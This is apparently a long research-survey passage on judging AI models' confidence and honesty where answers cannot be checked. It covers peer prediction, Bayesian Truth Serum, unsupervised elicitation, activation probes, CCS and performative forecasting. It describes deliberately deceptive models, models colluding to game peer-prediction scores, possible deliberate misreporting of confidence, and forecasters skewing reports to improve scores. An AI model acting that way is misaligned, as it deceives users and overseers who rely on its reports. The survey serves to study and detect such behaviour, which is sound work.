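Someone who reasons about a conjecture makes no new observations, and the ordinary laws of probability don't allow beliefs to change through thinking alone. Every theorem follows from the axioms of mathematics, so a coherent forecaster would have to be as sure of it as of the axioms, even before anyone had proved it. By that standard, a mathematician who gave Fermat's Last Theorem a 90% probability before it was proved in the 1990s was incoherent.

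*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a standard that a reasoner with limited time can meet. It treats the reasoner's probability for each mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Each day a slow process proves more theorems, the reasoner sets new prices, and traders buy and sell. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficient strategy and a limit on its possible losses can make unlimited profits. A strategy is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

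Traders can make money before a statement is proved. If the prices of some recognisable kind of statement kept climbing from 60 to 70 cents, a trader could repeatedly buy at 60 and sell at 70. A logical inductor must eventually stop making such predictable changes, so it comes to satisfy a version of the martingale property. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that it also becomes calibrated in certain senses. For example, if no efficient method can predict distant digits of π, a logical inductor learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular distant digit is a 7.

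These guarantees hold only in the long run, because the standard rules out only unlimited profits. A reasoner can misprice a million statements, lose a large sum to a trader and still meet the standard, provided the losses eventually stop. The standard also sets no date by which the reasoner's price for a particular conjecture must be sensible. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as impractical. Logical induction clearly defines good confidence in unproved mathematics, but users can't use it to check whether a model's 80% confidence in a conjecture is reasonable today.

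### Scoring answers against other answers

Economists have studied how to reward people for honesty when nobody can check their answers, as with product reviews. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed peer prediction, which scores an answer by how well it helps predict someone else's.

Suppose half of a set of proofs are valid, and two models each accept 80% of the valid proofs and 30% of the invalid ones. If one model accepts a proof, the other has a 66% chance of accepting it too, compared with 41% if the first rejects it. The evaluator uses each model's report to choose the matching forecast, 66% or 41%, that the other will report accepting the proof, then scores that forecast with the Brier score. Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, each model does best by reporting honestly if the other does.

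But the evaluator has to know all these rates in advance, and the models can lower their penalty by lying together. The expected penalty for honest models is 0.23. If both models accept every proof, the evaluator treats each acceptance as a 66% forecast that the other model will also accept, which is certain to happen, so the penalty is only 0.11.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) works without knowing the rates. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how common every answer will be. Accurate predictions earn points, and so do answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted. If a share $x_k$ of respondents give answer $k$, and the geometric mean of their predictions for that share is $y_k$, the answer earns

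$$\ln(x_k / y_k).$$

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply peer prediction to language models. In slides for a talk, Qiu and colleagues illustrate the underlying idea with a puzzle: how many times does a circle of radius 1 turn as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3? The obvious answer is 3, but the correct answer is 4, because travelling around the large circle adds a turn. Here is how the Bayesian Truth Serum might score an imaginary audience:

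| Answer | Share of audience | Share predicted by those who answer 3 | Share predicted by those who answer 4 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70% | 95% | 75% | −0.23 |
| 4 | 30% | 5% | 25% | 1.31 |

People who see the trap can guess what everyone else will answer, but people who miss it don't expect anyone to answer 4. So 4, the correct answer, is more common than the audience predicted, even though most of them got it wrong.

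A fringe belief can get a high score in the same way. Believers in a conspiracy theory usually know what most people think, and most people may underestimate how many believers there are.

### A small model that scores larger ones

In Qiu and colleagues' method, the models take turns as *source* and *target*, and another model acts as the *expert*. The expert gives a probability to the target's answer, sees the source's answer, and then gives a new probability. If $A_s$ and $A_t$ are the two answers, the source earns

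$$\log P(A_t \mid A_s) - \log P(A_t).$$

A source scores 0.92 if its answer raises the probability from 20% to 50%, and −0.69 if its answer lowers it from 20% to 10%. Each model's final score is its average score as a source across all targets and experts.

With this reward, lying no longer benefits the models in the proof example. If both models accepted every proof, an expert that knew this could already predict the target's answer with certainty, so each model would receive a reward of zero. Honest models would receive about 0.03 on average.

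Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives the models a higher reward. Both results assume that the models and the expert share a prior, meaning they start with the same beliefs about how everyone's answers are related. An honest answer here is whatever the model privately concluded, so the proof doesn't show that honest answers are accurate. Another equilibrium can also give the same reward as honesty. For example, if every model swapped "valid" and "invalid" and the expert knew it, their answers would predict one another just as well.

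Real models don't share a prior, but a second theorem shows that honesty is still approximately best if the priors come from one population and there are enough models and experts. Neither theorem covers models that collude.

In the main training experiment, Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score in each of 120,000 pairs. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 0.135 billion parameters. The second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy on questions from 85 subjects. It worked better than having a judge model grade the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

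Peer prediction was also better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones when the models differed greatly in size. Model judges did worse than chance when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked with experts more than 100 times smaller. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to small experts being unable to work out the answer themselves. They therefore rely heavily on the source, which helps them a lot if it is honest and misleads them badly if it is deceptive.

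Users of an AI system need to know whether its answers are correct as well as sincere, and here the results are much weaker. This table shows how strongly each method's scores correlated with correctness, for answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
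| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

These correlations are low partly because each answer is either right or wrong. The change of sign still matters, because it means peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers with the largest expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the best one, but this again requires extrapolating from checkable questions.

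The correlation between average score and average accuracy also varied widely by subject, from about 0.8 in mathematics and biology to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. A question about society in 2060 may have more in common with the humanities than with mathematics. Even where the method works well, its score only ranks answers, so we can't tell from a high score whether an answer deserves 80% or 95% confidence.

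### Labels that predict one another

A single model can also supply all the answers. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, search for a set of true-or-false labels that a model finds mutually predictable, meaning that it can infer each label from the others. If $x_i$ is a claim, $y_i$ is its label and $D$ is the whole set of labelled claims, the search tries to maximise

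$$\sum_i \log P\bigl(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\bigr).$$

Labelling everything "true" would make the labels easy to predict, so the method also applies simple rules, for example that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. It starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time.

Training on these labels worked almost as well as training on correct ones. Accuracy was 77.0% compared with 78.1% at judging solutions to mathematics problems, and 90.9% compared with 92.0% on TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions. The method also did better than people at telling which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time and the method about 80%, the same as training on correct labels.

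*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation, arguing that the model already learned the missing supervision from its original training text. If so, the method can bring out knowledge the model already has, but it cannot correct a mistake the model learned from the same text.

The method also cannot identify which concept the user wants. Wen and colleagues created a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun, and the method did no better than chance. It can also pick out the wrong concept. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method that needs less compute, along with several others. When a character in the prompt agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by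 more than 10 percentage points. On statements by politicians and others, the results of nearly all the methods matched political stance more closely than factual accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

Human opinion can be just as predictable as truth. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) successfully used Wen and colleagues' method to predict answers to opinion surveys. On questions people can't check, the most predictable set of labels might therefore describe what people would believe rather than what is true, as a human simulator does. Canavan and colleagues warn that this failure could go unnoticed without known answers.

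### Settling a forecast with a later forecast

For a forecast about 2060, a later forecast can serve as the peer. Suppose an evaluator scores today's probability $p$ against a probability $r$ that a better-informed forecaster gives in 2035, using

$$r \ln p + (1-r)\ln(1-p).$$

Today's forecaster does best by reporting the average value it expects $r$ to have. For example, a forecaster that believes 30% might give a 40% chance that the later forecast will be 60% and a 60% chance that it will be 10%. The average is 30%, so its best report is what it believes. This is the martingale property again, except that the forecaster trusts someone else's future beliefs instead of its own.

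If today's forecaster expects the later one to be biased, reporting its honest estimate no longer gets the best score. For example, a forecaster whose own estimate is 30%, but which expects the 2035 forecast to follow public opinion and average 50%, scores best by reporting 50%.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, design a prediction market based on this idea. Forecasters report one after another, and each can see the earlier reports. After each report, the market may close at random. The final forecast determines what all but a few participants earn. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that reporting honestly is in forecasters' interest under certain assumptions, one of which is that the final forecaster has more information than the earlier ones.

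An ordinary prediction market that paid out at its final price would be riskier. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) compares such a market to a bubble, because traders would be betting only on one another's bets. The review describes a market on whether scientific findings would replicate, which correctly predicted 75% of the outcomes. The organisers settled it at the final prices because the replications took too long. However, this isn't evidence that self-resolving markets work, because the traders had expected real outcomes to decide their pay.

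Researchers could run a fairer test with AI forecasters. They could take questions that resolve within a year, score the first forecasts against those made six months later, and then check whether scoring against the real outcomes gives the same ranking. If it does, that would support using the method over longer periods, although forecasters in 2026 and 2035 could still share a mistake that won't be discovered until 2060.

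### When models make the same mistakes

Other models' answers can reveal accuracy without an answer key if the models' errors are independent. Suppose two models are equally accurate on yes-or-no questions. If each is right with probability $p$, they agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions with equal accuracy, and their errors are independent. If they agree 68% of the time, an evaluator can work out that each is right 80% of the time, assuming that they do better than chance. Now suppose each is still right 80% of the time, but both get the same 10% of the questions wrong and their errors on the rest are independent. They then agree on 82% of the questions, and the same calculation puts their accuracy at 90%, which is too high because shared mistakes raise the agreement rate just as shared correct answers do.

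Copies of one model share many mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of agents built on the same model. Ten such agents are worth only about

$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.68} \approx 1.4$$

independent forecasters, and no number of extra copies would raise this above 1.5.

Models from different companies should be more independent, but how much more is hard to measure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 resolved questions and found that their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. It suggests that the models learned from overlapping text and similar human feedback. However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and because the outcome is the same for every model, it can produce a high correlation even when the forecasts are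 unrelated. For events that happen half the time, two forecasters who gave independent random probabilities around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86. The correlations in the paper therefore don't by themselves show that the models share mistaken beliefs.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) similarly argues that models can agree "too much" only relative to some baseline. Suppose two models always answer the easy half of a test correctly and guess independently on the hard half, where each question has two options. Both are wrong on 12.5% of the questions, twice the 6.25% that their overall accuracy of 75% would suggest, although neither influenced the other nor learned the same falsehood. This is a fair objection to claims about why models agree, but it doesn't help someone who wants to rely on their agreement, because both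 models are wrong just as often whatever the cause.

Qiu and colleagues tested whether peer prediction only rewards answers for resembling the majority. They used models from different families, or equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and small experts still did well at detecting deception. But the deceptive models mostly lied because a prompt told them to, while the honest ones tried to answer correctly, so the results may not apply to a sincere mistake that all the models share. Researchers could test this by training all the models on documents that contain the same false claim, then checking whether peer prediction rewards them for repeating it.

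The blog-post task is better evidence that these methods do more than recover human beliefs, because the labels were far more accurate than people's guesses. The TruthfulQA result is less convincing because the models have probably read corrections of many common misconceptions. Neither task shows what happens when the training text is wrong and contains no correction.

Agreement between models is stronger evidence when they rarely make the same mistakes. If five models are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and all give the same answer, that answer has a 99% chance of being right when their errors are independent, but only a 70% chance when they always make the same mistakes. A user can measure how often the models agree on a wrong answer by testing them on the most similar questions with known answers. It also helps to choose models that reach their answers in different ways,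 such as one that runs a climate simulation and another that reviews historical records, because a single error in the published literature is then less likely to make both wrong.

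## Can a model's internal state reveal confidence it does not report?

Much of what a model computes never appears in its answers, so comparing answers misses it. Researchers with access to a model's activations can train a probe to estimate whether the model's answer is correct, and probes are often better calibrated than the confidence the model states. But most probes are trained on questions with known answers, so relying on one for an unverifiable question means assuming that it still works there.

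### How a probe learns to predict correctness

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, trained probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model with extra training in forecasting. The questions concern news events, such as which court would hold the first hearing for a rapper charged with a terror offence. The model usually sees five news articles with each question. The training works like this:

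1. The model answers about 52,000 questions. For each one, it writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states the probability that the answer is correct.
2. Another language model compares each answer with what happened and marks it right or wrong.
3. The researchers record the activations at one of the model's 36 layers as it processes the prompt and its own reasoning, and condense them into a fixed-length list of numbers, $x$.
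4. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}.$$

5. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ to reduce the average penalty, which is $-\ln p$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ for a wrong one. The forecasting model itself doesn't change.

This penalty is a proper scoring rule, so the probe scores best when its output matches the share of answers with similar activations that are correct. To compare the probe with stated confidence, Sarfati and colleagues had the model answer 302 new questions ten times each, then calculated the expected calibration error (ECE) of both on the same answers. They repeated the comparison on questions from two other news sources and trained separate probes on two general-purpose models.

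| Model and questions | ECE of probe | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B, main test | 0.044 | 0.093 |
| Same model and probe, Sky Sports questions | 0.064 | 0.089 |
| Same model and probe, Al Jazeera questions | 0.140 | 0.178 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, with its own probe | 0.054 | 0.287 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, with its own probe | 0.102 | 0.255 |

On the main test, forecasts with a stated confidence of 93% were right only 70% of the time, and those at 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe was close to calibrated across the whole range. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have chosen the probe's layer and design partly from results on the same test questions, which would make its results look slightly better than they should, but they chose the GLM probes using separate questions.

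The forecaster's probe was no better than its stated confidence at separating right forecasts from wrong ones. Both had an AUROC of about 0.76, so the probe's advantage was entirely in calibration. A simpler fix might have worked as well, such as using the same marked forecasts to learn that a stated 93% should be read as 70%, but the paper doesn't report that comparison for forecasts. It does for one model on mathematics problems, where the corrected stated confidence had a lower ECE than the probe (0.125 against 0.143). For GLM-4.5-Air, by contrast, the probe clearly improved both discrimination and calibration.

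The forecaster's probe may partly detect whether an article already contains the answer. The model got 86–94% of questions right when an article contained the answer, and 26–33% when none did. No article contains the answer to a question about 2060, so a probe that relied on this cue would be less useful there.

### Removing the evidence behind a forecast

A user who can't check a forecast may try to judge it by the model's written reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether that reasoning reflects the evidence behind the forecast. They removed one article at a time from 354 questions and had the model forecast again, which gave 1,303 comparisons. In 460 of them, the stated probability moved by more than five percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs on the same prompt.

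Some of these 107 cases may be noise, because each stated probability was an average of only three runs. If single runs on the same prompt had a standard deviation of about seven points, chance alone would move the average by more than five points at least as often as the experiment found. The probe's estimate usually moved in the same direction as the forecast, including in 78.5% of the 107 cases, but this doesn't rule out noise, because the estimate would also follow random changes between runs.

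The model disclosed its use of misleading evidence more often. When the researchers inserted a false article into each of 489 questions, the model adopted the false evidence and cited it in 81% of cases, and adopted it without mentioning it in 2.5%.

The reasoning may come too late to influence the forecast much. Sarfati and colleagues made a larger version of the forecaster answer without reasoning first. On 67% of the main test questions, it gave the same answer that it gave most often after reasoning. Its average confidence on each question was also nearly the same with and without reasoning (correlation 0.90).

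A user could test a forecast for 2060 by removing evidence, since this doesn't require knowing the outcome. If removing an irrelevant article moves the forecast by 20 points across many runs, the user has good reason to distrust it. A forecast that changes only when relevant articles are removed could still be wrong.

### Internal confidence is not one thing

Researchers use "internal confidence" for several measurements. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on eight multiple-choice tasks, and with the variety of meanings among repeated answers on two others. It uses no probes. Across 30 open-weight models, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities on individual questions was only 0.135.

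One reason is that many models gave nearly every answer a confidence of 9 or 10 out of 10, so their stated confidence varied too little to track token probabilities closely. Criticism, praise or irrelevant remarks in the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened its relationship with token probabilities. The results don't show that the token probabilities were accurate, and Zhang and colleagues stress that these can be badly calibrated too.

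An internal signal can also be very accurate about something other than the answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced the result of an earlier step with a wrong one. Probes distinguished the altered problems from the originals almost perfectly, with AUROCs above 0.98. They also detected kinds of error absent from their training data. Yet four of the models answered without extended thinking, and none of their 258 responses each contained any expression of doubt.

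The same probes couldn't predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53, no better than chance. The activations may still have held information about the final answer, because the probes had learned to detect planted errors, not failures. The planted errors also probably caused few failures to predict, since the models got only 23–31% of the original problems right and the errors lowered this by just 4–8 points. Still, a probe that reliably detects that something is wrong may not help much in deciding whether to trust the answer.

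There is evidence that models use internal confidence when they decide whether to answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions, first with four answers and then with an added option to abstain. For one model, Gemma 3 27B, they took 25 questions on which it strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which it preferred its answer only slightly. They calculated the difference between the average activations for the two sets, then added it to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 other questions.

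| Change to the activations | Abstained | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest push towards low confidence | 66.5% | 59.2% |
| Strongest push towards high confidence | 7.0% | 53.7% |

Without any change, the model abstained 28.2% of the time. The experiment shows that something in the activations controls abstention, but it may not be purely confidence. The researchers chose the two sets by how much the model preferred answering to abstaining, so the difference could partly represent a tendency to pick the abstain option. A separate result in four models supports a role for confidence, because confidence measured before the models could abstain predicted which questions they would later decline.

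A signal that controls a model's behaviour can still be poor at predicting whether its answers are right. A probe of Gemma's activations just before it answered predicted whether the answer would be right with an AUROC of only 0.59. Stated confidence was worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. But when Kumaran and colleagues controlled for token probabilities, stated confidence still helped predict abstention in all four models.

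### What a gap shows without an answer key

Sarfati and colleagues knew how the events turned out, so they could tell that the probe was right and the stated confidence was wrong. On a question nobody can verify, someone who sees a stated confidence of 93% and a probe estimate of 70% knows only that the two disagree.

For a set of questions, the disagreement does guarantee some error. If $s$ is the average stated confidence, $i$ the average internal confidence and $a$ the unknown accuracy, then

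$$|s-a| + |i-a| \ge |s-i|.$$

If a model's stated confidence averages 90% and a probe of its internal state gives an average of 60% on the same questions, at least one of them differs from the model's actual accuracy by 15 points or more. But we can't tell which from the gap alone. The stated confidence could be exactly right and the probe 30 points too low, or the probe could be right and the stated confidence 30 points too high.

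The gap doesn't reveal its own cause either. The model might be misreporting its confidence on purpose, it might be bad at describing its own state, or the probe might be weak. Further tests can make one explanation more likely:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model misreports on purpose | The gap grows when the model gains from seeming sure |
| The model describes its state poorly | Stated figures bunch at a few values, and the gap doesn't depend on what the model gains |
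| The probe is weak | Probes trained on different questions give different figures |

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to close the gap between internal and stated confidence by training Gemma 3 4B. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, while probes of its internal state reached up to 0.837. Cacioli trained the model to state a confidence based on how many of its ten sampled answers to a question were correct. The version planned in advance failed, lowering the AUROC to 0.509. Its training data included only questions on which the model's most common answer was right, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence.

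When Cacioli included all the questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774, but this second attempt wasn't part of the original plan and needs replication. The retrained model's stated confidence was almost always either 5% or 95%. Answers given 5% confidence were right 22% of the time, and those given 95% were right 77% of the time. The model's accuracy on trivia also fell from 57% to 50%.

The bunching near 100% suggests that this model was describing its internal state poorly rather than hiding it. The success of the training provides little further evidence for this, because training on accurate reports could also correct a model that had been misreporting on purpose.

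### Four combinations of confidence

A user with both figures can sort answers into four groups. The shares and accuracies in this table are made-up examples of results on checkable questions. The last column gives what a user can reasonably conclude about an answer that can't be checked.

| Stated | Internal | Share of answers | Right | Conclusion on an unverifiable question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
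| High | High | 50% | 85% | The comparison gives no warning, but the answer still needs independent support |
| High | Low | 25% | 50% | Don't rely on the stated figure; look for the missing evidence or a faulty step |
| Low | High | 5% | 70% | Find out why the model hedged, but don't adopt the higher figure |
| Low | Low | 20% | 30% | Treat the answer as a lead to investigate, not as false |

High confidence in both a model's internal state and its reported answer is weaker evidence than it looks, because both can come from the same mistake, such as mathematicians' earlier expectation that the exponent of matrix multiplication was 2.

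If a model states high confidence but a probe of its internal state indicates low confidence, caution is sensible whichever signal is wrong, as long as the user can wait or investigate. If only the probe indicates high confidence, the model's answer may be more likely to be correct than its stated confidence suggests, but the probe's figure may also be too high on an unfamiliar subject. Acting on that figure would mean taking a larger risk based on the less tested signal.

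The accuracies measured earlier (85%, 50%, 70% and 30%) may not hold for unverifiable questions, but the user can check whether the share of answers in each group stays the same. If answers with high stated and low internal confidence rise from 25% of the total to 60%, the new questions differ in some way that affects at least one signal, which makes the earlier accuracies especially doubtful. Unchanged shares would be mildly reassuring, though accuracy could have fallen without affecting either signal.

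The choice of cut-off can also create a misleading pattern. Ghosh and colleagues compared stated confidence, adjusted for calibration, with behavioural confidence, measured by agreement among repeated answers. Using 50% to divide high confidence from low, they found 86 cases of low stated and high behavioural confidence, and nine of the opposite. But the adjusted stated confidence almost never exceeded 50%, so few answers could count as high on that measure. The average difference between the two measures was close to zero. The size of the gap for each answer therefore matters, as well as the group the answer falls into.

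### Do probes carry over to harder questions?

Using a probe to check stated confidence on an unverifiable question is circular, because the probe was trained to identify correct answers on questions people could check. Trusting its output requires the same extrapolation to unverifiable questions as trusting the stated confidence.

A probe may succeed by using information that is already in the question's wording. Ghosh and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a model's repeated answers would agree, then compared them with a simple classifier given only the words of the question. On factual questions, the classifier did at least as well as the probe in nine of eleven comparisons, at the earliest layer where the probe became useful. An evaluator can run the same comparison before concluding that a probe has detected information available only from the model's internal state.

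The most encouraging evidence comes from harder questions in the same subject. Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 145 problems from AIME and AMC, two American mathematics competitions. For Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083, while token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.752 and an ECE of 0.270. For a version of the model trained to state calibrated confidence, the probe's AUROC was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for token probabilities. AIME problems are generally harder than AMC ones, so part of these AUROCs may come from telling the two competitions apart.

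Probes do worse on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. *No Answer Needed* (2025) trained probes on trivia questions to predict, before a model answered, whether it would be right. The probes were close to chance on the arithmetic problems in GSM8k, no matter how many trivia questions they were trained on. This suggests that the activations that signal a known fact differ from those that signal a correct calculation.

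*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found a similar limit within factual questions. Probes that separate true statements from false ones transferred well between simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, with all five prompt styles the researchers used. Even a probe trained directly on one harder task, which involved counting items in a list of five cities, reached an AUROC of only about 0.8. Shortening the list to three cities barely helped. So how hard a task looks to people may not predict where a probe will fail.

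An evaluator could train a probe on easy questions and test it on progressively harder ones from the subject of interest. If the probe stayed well calibrated at every level, it would be more reasonable to trust it on questions slightly harder than those people can check. A forecast for 2060 could still be a different kind of task, as arithmetic was for the trivia probes.

### Finding truth without labels

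A probe that learned without marked answers would seem to avoid the circularity. Burns, Ye and colleagues proposed a way to train one, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). The researcher gives the model yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?", each one twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and records the activations. The researcher then subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No", which makes it harder for the probe to detect only which word came last.

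The probe then assigns each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ for "Yes" and $p^-$ for "No". Training minimises

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1-p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 100%. With that term alone, the probe could give 50% to everything, so the second term rewards a clear choice.

Across ten datasets and five models, all of them now old and small, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. It also resisted misleading prompts. When Burns and colleagues first showed the model UnifiedQA a series of wrong answers, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%.

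CCS isn't designed to give calibrated confidence. If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, assigning 70% to the claim and 30% to its negation gives a penalty of $0.3^2 = 0.09$, while assigning 100% and 0% gives none. Training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty even when the evidence is mixed. The penalty is also the same if the probe swaps true and false. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose whichever labelling was more accurate, which requires known answers, though they also describe a method that doesn't.

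Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, raised a more basic objection. Take any feature $h$ of a question that is either 0 or 1, such as whether the question mentions a city. A probe that sets $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$ has a penalty of

$$\bigl[h - (1-(1-h))\bigr]^2 + \min(h, 1-h)^2 = 0.$$

A probe can get a perfect score on the CCS objective by tracking a feature that has nothing to do with truth. The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice.

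"Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery" tested whether CCS probes could classify film reviews as positive or negative. When the researchers randomly added the word "Banana" to half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of the probes perfectly identified which word was there. When the prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as always giving wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes repeated her wrong answers about companies but were accurate on other topics.

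These probes behaved like a human simulator, giving the answer a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that, on the film reviews, the probes may instead have detected only whether Alice's word matched the word at the end of the prompt. More consistency rules might rule out crude distractions such as "Banana", but a person's beliefs can also be consistent, so probes might still track those beliefs instead of the truth.

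*LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) found that CCS is unreliable on datasets that don't isolate a single feature distinguishing the two versions of each question. The usual tests also omit conditions that matter for forecasting. Burns and colleagues balanced the possible answers in each dataset, but the correct answer to most long-range questions about rare events is probably "no". Canavan and colleagues note that earlier work on learning without labels had not examined such imbalanced datasets, or tasks that the model can't do at all.

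Even on unverifiable questions, an evaluator can test a probe trained without labels by adding a stranger's opinion to randomly chosen prompts. If the probe's answers follow that opinion, it hasn't isolated what the model knows. Passing this test doesn't prove that it has, because the probe could be following an opinion common throughout the model's training text, which no change to the prompt would remove.

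## Can a forecaster be honest when its forecast affects the outcome or its own interests?

A forecaster that knows the right probability may still do better by announcing a different one. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast changes nothing else, but people usually ask for forecasts in order to act on them. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that predicts the fastest route home from a concert. If enough drivers take that route, it stops being the fastest. Conversely, if a bank expects a customer to default and therefore charges a higher interest rate, default becomes more likely.

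A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is called a performative prediction. An honest forecaster has to announce a probability that is still right after people have reacted to it. If $f(p)$ is the probability of the event after the forecaster announces $p$, an honest forecast is a fixed point, where $f(p) = p$.

### How changing the outcome can improve a score

Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening if nobody forecasts it, and any forecast pulls that chance two-fifths of the way towards the announced number. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, calls this effect drift. Inflation may work this way, because people who expect prices to rise may buy early and push prices up. After the forecaster announces $p$, the probability is

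$$f(p) = 0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4p = 0.36 + 0.4p.$$

The only fixed point is 60%, but a forecaster who wants the best expected Brier score should announce 80%.

| Announced | True probability afterwards | Squared inaccuracy | Variance of outcome | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 0.004 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 70% | 64% | 0.004 | 0.230 | 0.234 |
| 80% | 68% | 0.014 | 0.218 | 0.232 |
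| 90% | 72% | 0.032 | 0.202 | 0.234 |
| 100% | 76% | 0.058 | 0.182 | 0.240 |

The expected loss is the sum of the two columns before it, a split that Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, use to explain the problem:

$$\text{expected loss} = \bigl(p - f(p)\bigr)^2 + f(p)\bigl(1 - f(p)\bigr).$$

Unlike an ordinary forecaster, this one can affect the variance of the outcome. Announcing 80% instead of 60% raises the event's chance from 60% to 68%, which makes it easier to predict. The announcement adds 0.0144 to the expected penalty for inaccuracy but removes 0.0224 of variance, so the forecaster's total expected penalty falls by 0.008.

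The distortion depends on how much influence the forecaster has. If forecasts pulled the probability only 1% of the way towards the announced number, the best report would be 60.1%. If they pulled it halfway, the best report would be 100%, and the true probability would then be 80%.

Chan considers auditing the forecaster and penalising it more the further its report is from the original probability. This moves the best report closer to 60%, but no finite penalty makes 60% the best report while the forecaster also earns a strictly proper score. Replacing that score with a fixed reward, combined with audits, would make 60% the best report. However, the auditor would need a way to recognise the right probability, which people lack on an unverifiable question. Chan also notes that it is unclear how to penalise an AI system this way.

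### How far can the best report be from the truth?

The example is typical. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that if the effect of forecasts is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. The result holds for every smooth, strictly proper scoring rule. For a yes-or-no event and the Brier score, setting the derivative of the expected loss to zero shows why:

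$$p - f(p) = f'(p)\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

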